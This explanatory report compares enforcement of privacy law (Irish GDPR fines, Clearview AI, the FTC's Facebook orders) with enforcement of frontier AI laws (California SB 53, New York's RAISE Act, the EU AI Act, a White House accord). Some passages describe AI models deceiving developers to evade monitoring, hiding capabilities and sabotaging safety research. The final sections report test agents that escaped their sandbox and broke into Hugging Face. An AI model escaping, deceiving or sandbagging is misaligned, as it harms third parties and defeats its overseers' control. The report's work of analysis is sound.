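| Who received the fines | Fines imposed | Total imposed | Fines collected | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
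| Large technology companies | 13 | €4.03 billion | 2 | €17.5 million |
| Everyone else | 22 | €3.3 million | 19 | €2.6 million |

The second row includes hospitals, councils, universities, a bank and a small charity, and most of them paid. The regulator collected two fines from technology companies, €17 million from Facebook and €450,000 from Twitter, and the Facebook fine was the largest it had collected from anyone. By September, total fines had grown to about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

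Companies that haven't paid their fines aren't necessarily evading them. They are entitled to appeal, and a judge should review a penalty of a billion euros. According to *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026), the regulator said that it considered none of the money uncollectable and that many of the cases depended on WhatsApp's case.

WhatsApp's case shows how long that can take. The company was fined €225 million in August 2021 and tried to challenge the European board's part in the decision. The General Court held that WhatsApp could not sue the board. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) reversed that ruling in February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, and sent the case back without deciding the challenge itself. A ruling on how the regulators calculated the fine would let several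 other appeals move forward, according to Foo (2026), in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*.

LinkedIn, which Ireland fined €310 million in October 2024, was also still arguing about preliminary questions two years later, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Delay is valuable to a company in this position because it keeps the money in the meantime and may still win. Larger fines give companies more reason to appeal, so the penalties large enough to deter a company like Meta also take the longest to collect.

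The investigations are slow as well. In February 2020 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into Google's handling of users' location data. It fined the company €403 million on 21 September 2026, for violations between May 2018 and February 2020. Google challenged the fine in court within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

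That inquiry was unusually long. Judging by the regulator's reference numbers, which appear to give the year and month each inquiry began, ten earlier fines on technology companies followed inquiries lasting about one and a half to six years, with a median of about three.

Very few complaints end in a fine. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 11,734 concluded cases and four fines for the Irish regulator in 2025, or about one fine for every 2,900 cases. The ratio makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because many cases are small disputes that staff can settle with a letter, while one inquiry into TikTok can cover every user in Europe. Across the EU, noyb calculated from official figures that about 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

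### Clearview AI

Meta has offices in Dublin and a lot of business to lose, so it will pay if its appeals fail. Clearview AI, a New York company, had neither of these reasons to pay. It copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and sold police forces a tool for matching new photographs against them.

The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, accusing the company of ignoring the fines.

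The regulators had a good legal case against Clearview, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU. A British tribunal applying almost identical rules threw out a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The regulators saw a gap in enforcement rather than the gap in coverage that Clearview saw, and winning the legal argument did not get their fines paid. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which might at least affect where they could travel.

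An Illinois law did more to restrict Clearview than European privacy law did. The ACLU sued Clearview under the law, which requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to stop serving Illinois police and other state agencies. The Illinois law was no stricter than Europe's in most respects, but it had more effect because an Illinois court could enforce a judgment against an American company.

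### The Facebook orders

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the FTC has mostly relied on its power to punish deceptive business practices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine, which the FTC usually cannot impose for a first offense of this kind. It promised not to mislead users again and to get their consent before overriding their privacy settings. It also had to run a privacy program, which an outside assessor would check every two years for twenty years.

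Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls, and PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that they were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about its users through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The public learned the scale of the data collection from journalists in March 2018.

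The assessor, an accounting firm, worked for Facebook and relied heavily on what Facebook's managers told it, so the arrangement was a form of self-reporting. The firm also tested whether Facebook had the right procedures rather than whether outsiders were taking users' data.

The FTC's second attempt was much stronger. In July 2019, sixteen months after confirming that it was investigating, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the first order. That was nearly twenty times the largest privacy penalty until then. Facebook paid, and the amount was about as much as Ireland has imposed in fines on all companies since 2018. The existing order helped the FTC, because it is easier to prove that a company broke its own written promise than to establish what a general law requires. Settling also benefited Facebook by releasing it from other claims that it had violated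 the first order.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly for that reason. They complained that it left Facebook's business model unchanged and let its executives off without proper investigation. One was Rebecca Slaughter, whose later firing led to the Supreme Court ruling that now troubles European regulators. The new order did require Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally, and a false statement could bring criminal penalties. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of violating this order as well, which Meta denied.

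### Paperwork and practice

The PwC reports are a nearly perfect example of what the law professor Ari Waldman describes in the article *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021). He argues that companies satisfy privacy law largely with paperwork. Privacy laws use vague terms such as "reasonable" security or privacy "by design", and let companies decide what they mean. The companies' lawyers and consultants respond with policies, training courses, impact assessments and audits. Regulators and judges need some way to tell good companies from bad ones, so they come to treat these documents as compliance, and the industry ends up writing the rules it is supposed to follow.

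Waldman took this theory from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had found that American courts gave employers credit for having a grievance procedure without looking closely at whether it reduced discrimination. Waldman's account also resembles Margo Schlanger's criticism of legalism at the NSA.

His main evidence is interviews with people in the industry, which can show how paper compliance happens but not how common it is. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that. It examined the consent pop-ups on British websites that used the five most popular suppliers. Most of these sites had bought a product meant to make them compliant, but only 11.8 percent met a minimal reading of the legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. In an experiment, removing the refuse button from the first screen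 raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

The best-known reply is Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), which drew on interviews with corporate privacy officers. It found that vague rules, backed by an FTC that might act unpredictably, gave these officers influence over how companies designed their products. A precise rule would have let managers comply as a formality and ignore the officers. However, the people interviewed had reason to think their own jobs mattered.

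Stronger evidence comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), in which the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing than they otherwise would have. They could not have done this just by rewriting their privacy policies. They may still have treated the remaining data badly, but they had less to leak, sell or hand to an intelligence agency.

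Other effects of the GDPR faded. Garrett Johnson and colleagues, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), counted the outside technology companies that websites shared visitors' data with. The number fell by 15 percent just after the law took effect but returned to its old level by the end of 2018. During the dip, websites were more likely to drop small vendors than Google, which gained market share. A plausible explanation is that website owners were nervous in the first few months and relaxed when no large fines followed.

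Waldman's argument is therefore strongest where the company writes the form that proves its own compliance, and weaker where keeping data costs money and creates legal risk. It also depends on what the regulator asks for. The French authority could act on cookies without waiting for Ireland, because cookies fall under an older law outside the lead-authority system. In January 2022 it fined Google €150 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and gave the company three months to fix this or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. That April, Google began adding a "reject all" button for its users in Europe.

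## What do AI laws require, and who can check compliance?

AI laws mostly require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to write down how they manage severe risks, follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents. Only the European Union's AI Act expressly lets officials demand access to a model and test it. California's and New York's laws depend largely on what companies report, and the White House Accord of September 2026 depends on auditors the companies hire. The two state laws also define which models they cover by the computing used to train them, so they probably miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

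### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, are *large* frontier developers and have more duties.

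A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks from the federal government's lawful activity do not count.

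The company is then legally required to follow its framework. If it doesn't, prosecutors can rely on the company's own broken promise, as the Federal Trade Commission could against Facebook in 2019. But the company also decides how much to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation, so the company can comply by reporting that it used none. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

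All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. If hackers steal a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run a copy) and nobody has been hurt, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft.

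A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around its monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer first judges whether an incident meets these conditions, and if it decides that one does not, the state will probably never hear of it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments brought it much closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended text, *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk almost word for word.

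Where the two laws differ, New York's is mostly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. That period begins once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain much time by putting off a formal conclusion.

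Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more information, such as what a company learned after an incident.

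In both states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. A startup with plenty of investors' money and little revenue could train a model above the laws' threshold, conceal an incident and owe no penalty under either act. This gap matters only if such a company exists.

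Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In 2026, EU lawmakers delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

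Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Most must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

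A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties. Companies that follow it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They would therefore have to tell the AI Office even about a theft that they could lawfully keep from California and New York.

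The AI Office can also demand documents from a company. If those don't show whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the company's model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning the office about a model. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

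A company that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules, which is 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines without going through Ireland's regulator, which handles most large privacy cases.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments over regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

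The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on dates for four of its goals. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

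The accord still goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it calls for an outside audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor to send the state attorney general a summary of the findings. Legislators removed these requirements before they passed the bill.

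The value of the accord's audits will depend on what the auditors can see and whom they tell. Even an outside assessor working under a legally binding order approved Facebook's privacy controls despite the Cambridge Analytica leak. However, a company that publicly promises an audit and then lies about the result might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, so the accord may have some legal consequences.

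### The rules side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Six companies that signed |
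| What must they disclose, and to whom? | Training-data summary to the public; documentation and serious incidents to the AI Office | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risk summaries to the state | As in California, plus registration and ownership details to the state | Nothing by law |
| Who can inspect? | AI Office or experts it appoints | Nobody under the act itself | Nobody under the act itself | Auditors the companies hire |
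| What is the largest penalty? | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None |
| Who can sue? | The Commission fines companies directly; approved consumer groups may be able to sue | Attorney general for penalties; employees over retaliation | Attorney general only | Nobody, under the accord itself |

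For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which such a company takes in every ten or eleven minutes. Prosecutors could seek more by counting several violations, but they would need 1,500 to match the EU fine. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register, or $365,000 a year. A state lawsuit would still embarrass a company, and the company could lose customers if a judge found that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk.

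The state laws also give the public no way to sue over a violation. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue, and only the state attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53, so whether someone has standing hardly matters. In Europe, approved consumer organizations can enforce the EU AI Act through group lawsuits, but it is uncertain whether they could sue a model developer for skipping a safety evaluation.

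### Models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high.

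California's definition of a frontier model counts all the computing used to train it, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which developers improve a model by rewarding good answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Claude model took 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10^25, is below the threshold of 10^26, so this is not a frontier model, however capable it may be. If Anthropic later used another 2 × 10^25 operations to update it, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version would be a frontier model.

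SB 53 almost certainly applies to Anthropic. The company is a frontier developer if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it has. Its revenue is also far above $500 million.

But most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models. For the hypothetical model at 9 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic would not have to publish a risk summary, apply its framework or report an incident. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The main exception is its whistleblower protection, which covers employees of a frontier developer who warn about any of the developer's general-purpose models, even one below the compute threshold.

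California has no other way to bring such a model under the law, because SB 53 does not let any official designate a model as dangerous based on its capabilities. The result is the same in New York, where a new office can write rules to carry out the act, but a court would probably not let it replace a number that legislators wrote into the definition.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower. The hypothetical model is nine times over it, so its developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, unless it could show that the model did not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law.

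The White House Accord applies to Anthropic because Anthropic signed it, whatever its models' training took.

How to count the computing used to train a model is also open to interpretation. A company might train a very large model that it never releases, then use that model's output to train a smaller one for sale. Under the preamble of the AI Act, the computing used to generate this synthetic data counts toward the smaller model's total. SB 53 does not mention it, so a company could reasonably leave it out, and nobody outside would know which reading it had chosen. This could become an interpretation gap like the one over "relevant" phone records, although no secret court would have approved the company's reading.

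The threshold has the advantage that a company can estimate its computing before training starts, when it can't know for certain what a model will be able to do. It also spares small companies and university laboratories. California's legislators admitted in the law's findings that models "behind the frontier" might become dangerous and need further legislation, but they do not seem to have expected models at the frontier to fall below the threshold. Kaplan says such models fall below it because better algorithms have recently done more than extra computing to make models capable. If that continues, a fixed threshold will miss more of the most capable models every year.

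The remedy depends on who can change the definition. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, points out that regulators can draw on their expertise and update a definition far more easily than a legislature can. A statutory definition, however, has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general update one of the law's definitions, according to CalMatters' summary of the earlier bill, but dropped the idea.

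The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan's remark about the public estimates suggests that outsiders often can't do this now. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office, would use the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

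### Who can look inside

Under the two state laws, a company measures its own computing, assesses its own risks, decides whether an event was an incident and judges whether it has followed its framework. The state then receives the results. Neither act lets an official visit the company or test a model. State attorneys general can subpoena documents when they investigate, but they need some reason to start investigating.

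That reason could come from the public. According to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), from the local radio station WRFA, anyone may report a suspected incident to New York's office. California has a similar channel. These channels could help with harm that people can see, such as a cyberattack that a company's customers trace back to a model, but they are much less useful for what happens inside a company. Officials must review the incident reports that developers send, but they may ignore those from the public.

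New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, and was still hiring for it.

The AI Act also begins with self-reporting. Developers tell the Commission when they cross the threshold, test their own models and report their own incidents. The difference is that the AI Office can check what they report. It may not do so often, because few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and the office needs to know enough to suspect a problem. Even so, a company has more reason to describe its model accurately if it expects an outsider to test it.

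### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities what a company left out of a report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and usually share the reports with directors and officers each quarter.

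The protection has some force. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found hidden test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that their employer is breaking a law. That may not help if the danger is legal, as it could be with a model below SB 53's threshold. SB 53 probably would not protect a contractor like Edward Snowden, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

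New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general law. The EU protects a wider group. Its AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act, and that directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The directive also protects some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities fail to act on a report.

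### Should the reports be secret?

California and New York exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from their public records laws. The public will see only yearly reports that combine the incidents and omit the companies' names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. In the documents they publish, companies may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

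There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. A report on how someone tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon could show others how to do it, and a report on a stolen model could expose a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. California's legislators also worried that publication could compromise the response to an incident. Competitors would read published reports too. And since the states rely on companies to report incidents, they have an interest in not making each report a public relations disaster.

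The main argument against this secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether officials are doing their job. Suppose California announces that it reviewed four incidents in a year. Readers could not tell whether one company had all four, whether the same safeguard failed each time, or whether the state did anything in response. They also could not tell whether a company had failed to report an incident. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a report that conceals who was involved may have to leave out most of the useful detail.

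AI safety reports can be kept from the public and still be shared among governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act already lets its office send the reports to other government bodies, where they remain exempt from disclosure.

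Independent experts can also check confidential material without publishing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic gave METR a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and tried to mark where its own conclusions did too. The review gave readers an assessment from outside Anthropic, though they still had to trust METR.

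Anthropic agreed to that review voluntarily, and another company could refuse one without breaking either state law. New York may change this. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop their models.

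## What has happened where AI rules have already been tested?

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, has the best compliance data of any AI rule, and few employers visibly follow it. In the law's first months, researchers found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted the kind of bias audit it requires. A state audit later found 17 possible violations in a group of companies where the city had found only one. The rules for frontier developers are much newer and have so far led to a public accusation against OpenAI in California and requests for information from the European Commission, but apparently no penalties.

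### Hiring software in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool. Anyone suing the employer under ordinary discrimination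 law could use the published ratio as evidence.

The city left much of the audit undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors must decide for themselves how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave out some past data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the omission. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list unreliable data among the problems they had building a tool for these audits.

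A bigger weakness is that each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 résumés. The ranking has in effect rejected 1,950 people, but the employer can say the recruiter made the decision and the ranking was one factor among several. It does not have to explain that judgment to the city or anyone else.

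For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit, but the researchers did not accuse the rest of breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a problem the researchers called "null compliance".

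Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to drop the tool or to conclude that the law did not cover it. The law would have worked only if they dropped the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its work. According to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of noncompliance across 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones. This is better evidence of weak enforcement than the students' count, because both teams looked at the same companies. But the Comptroller's staff did not prove any of the 17, and several could involve the same employer.

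The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. Those are the employers most likely to be breaking the law. Complaints can't make up for this, because applicants usually don't know that an undisclosed AI tool has rejected them.

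Local Law 144 is therefore weak mainly because employers can privately decide that it does not cover them and because the city misses violations. The size of the fines matters less. The first is at most $500, but later ones can reach $1,500 for each day of violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about half a million dollars. The law did change some behavior, since few of the 18 employers that published an audit would probably have done so without it.

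Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Nobody seems to have repeated either count since, so it is unclear whether compliance has improved. The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August that, according to another state audit, the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of these tools.

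### The Seoul promises

Frontier developers made voluntary promises before any law required them to publish safety plans. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would set limits on acceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies signed later.

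When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, scored the original 16 companies and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. The test was strict, because a company that published a framework but left out one promised element would fail.

By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks and other signatories that had none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. The other nine published theirs afterwards, several in the last days before the Paris deadline. Some might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that the promise had an effect, even though nobody could enforce it.

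Publishing a framework is the easiest of the signatories' promises to keep and to check. The promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous matters more, but outsiders could test it only if a company found such a model and told them. A signatory that published nothing broke no law, a legal gap that California partly closed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

### The first accusation under SB 53

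The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, the company had violated its own framework and therefore the law.

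OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project answered that, in that case, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

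If the Midas Project is right, this is an interpretation gap, and it was unusually convenient for OpenAI because the company both wrote the rule and decided what it meant. The NSA had to persuade a court to accept its reading of "relevant". But OpenAI published its reading in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders could dispute it at once, while the public learned of the NSA's reading only after seven years. SB 53 requires companies to publish frameworks and model reports partly to make this kind of criticism possible.

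The California attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have brought a case since. A prosecutor would have to show that the framework meant what the Midas Project says it meant, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was above the law's computing threshold.

### Agents that escaped their tests

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act in August 2026, just after an incident that might call for them. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of them escaped the testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not discover this until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*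 (2026), from a later lawsuit against the company.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded answers from the company. In a letter of 4 August, sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated. The agents had escaped through a software vulnerability.

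SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach to California. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody seems to have been hurt. This gap in the law's coverage is surprising because an AI system that escapes and attacks a real company is close to what the law's supporters feared.

In Europe, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organizations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests in October. The office had decided that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies replied, unlike Clearview AI, which denied that European privacy law applied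 to it. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Commission may not have a rule to enforce. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute that it does. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were still in testing. The exemption is reasonable because developers have to test dangerous abilities before they release a model. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

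If the lawyers are right, the Act has a coverage gap, and the office's powers to inspect models and impose fines would not help, but if the Commission is right, there may be no gap. The office took about ten weeks after gaining its powers to send its questions. That is fast compared with the years Ireland's privacy regulator has typically taken to finish an inquiry, though sending a request is much easier than proving a violation.

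### What Anthropic reported about itself

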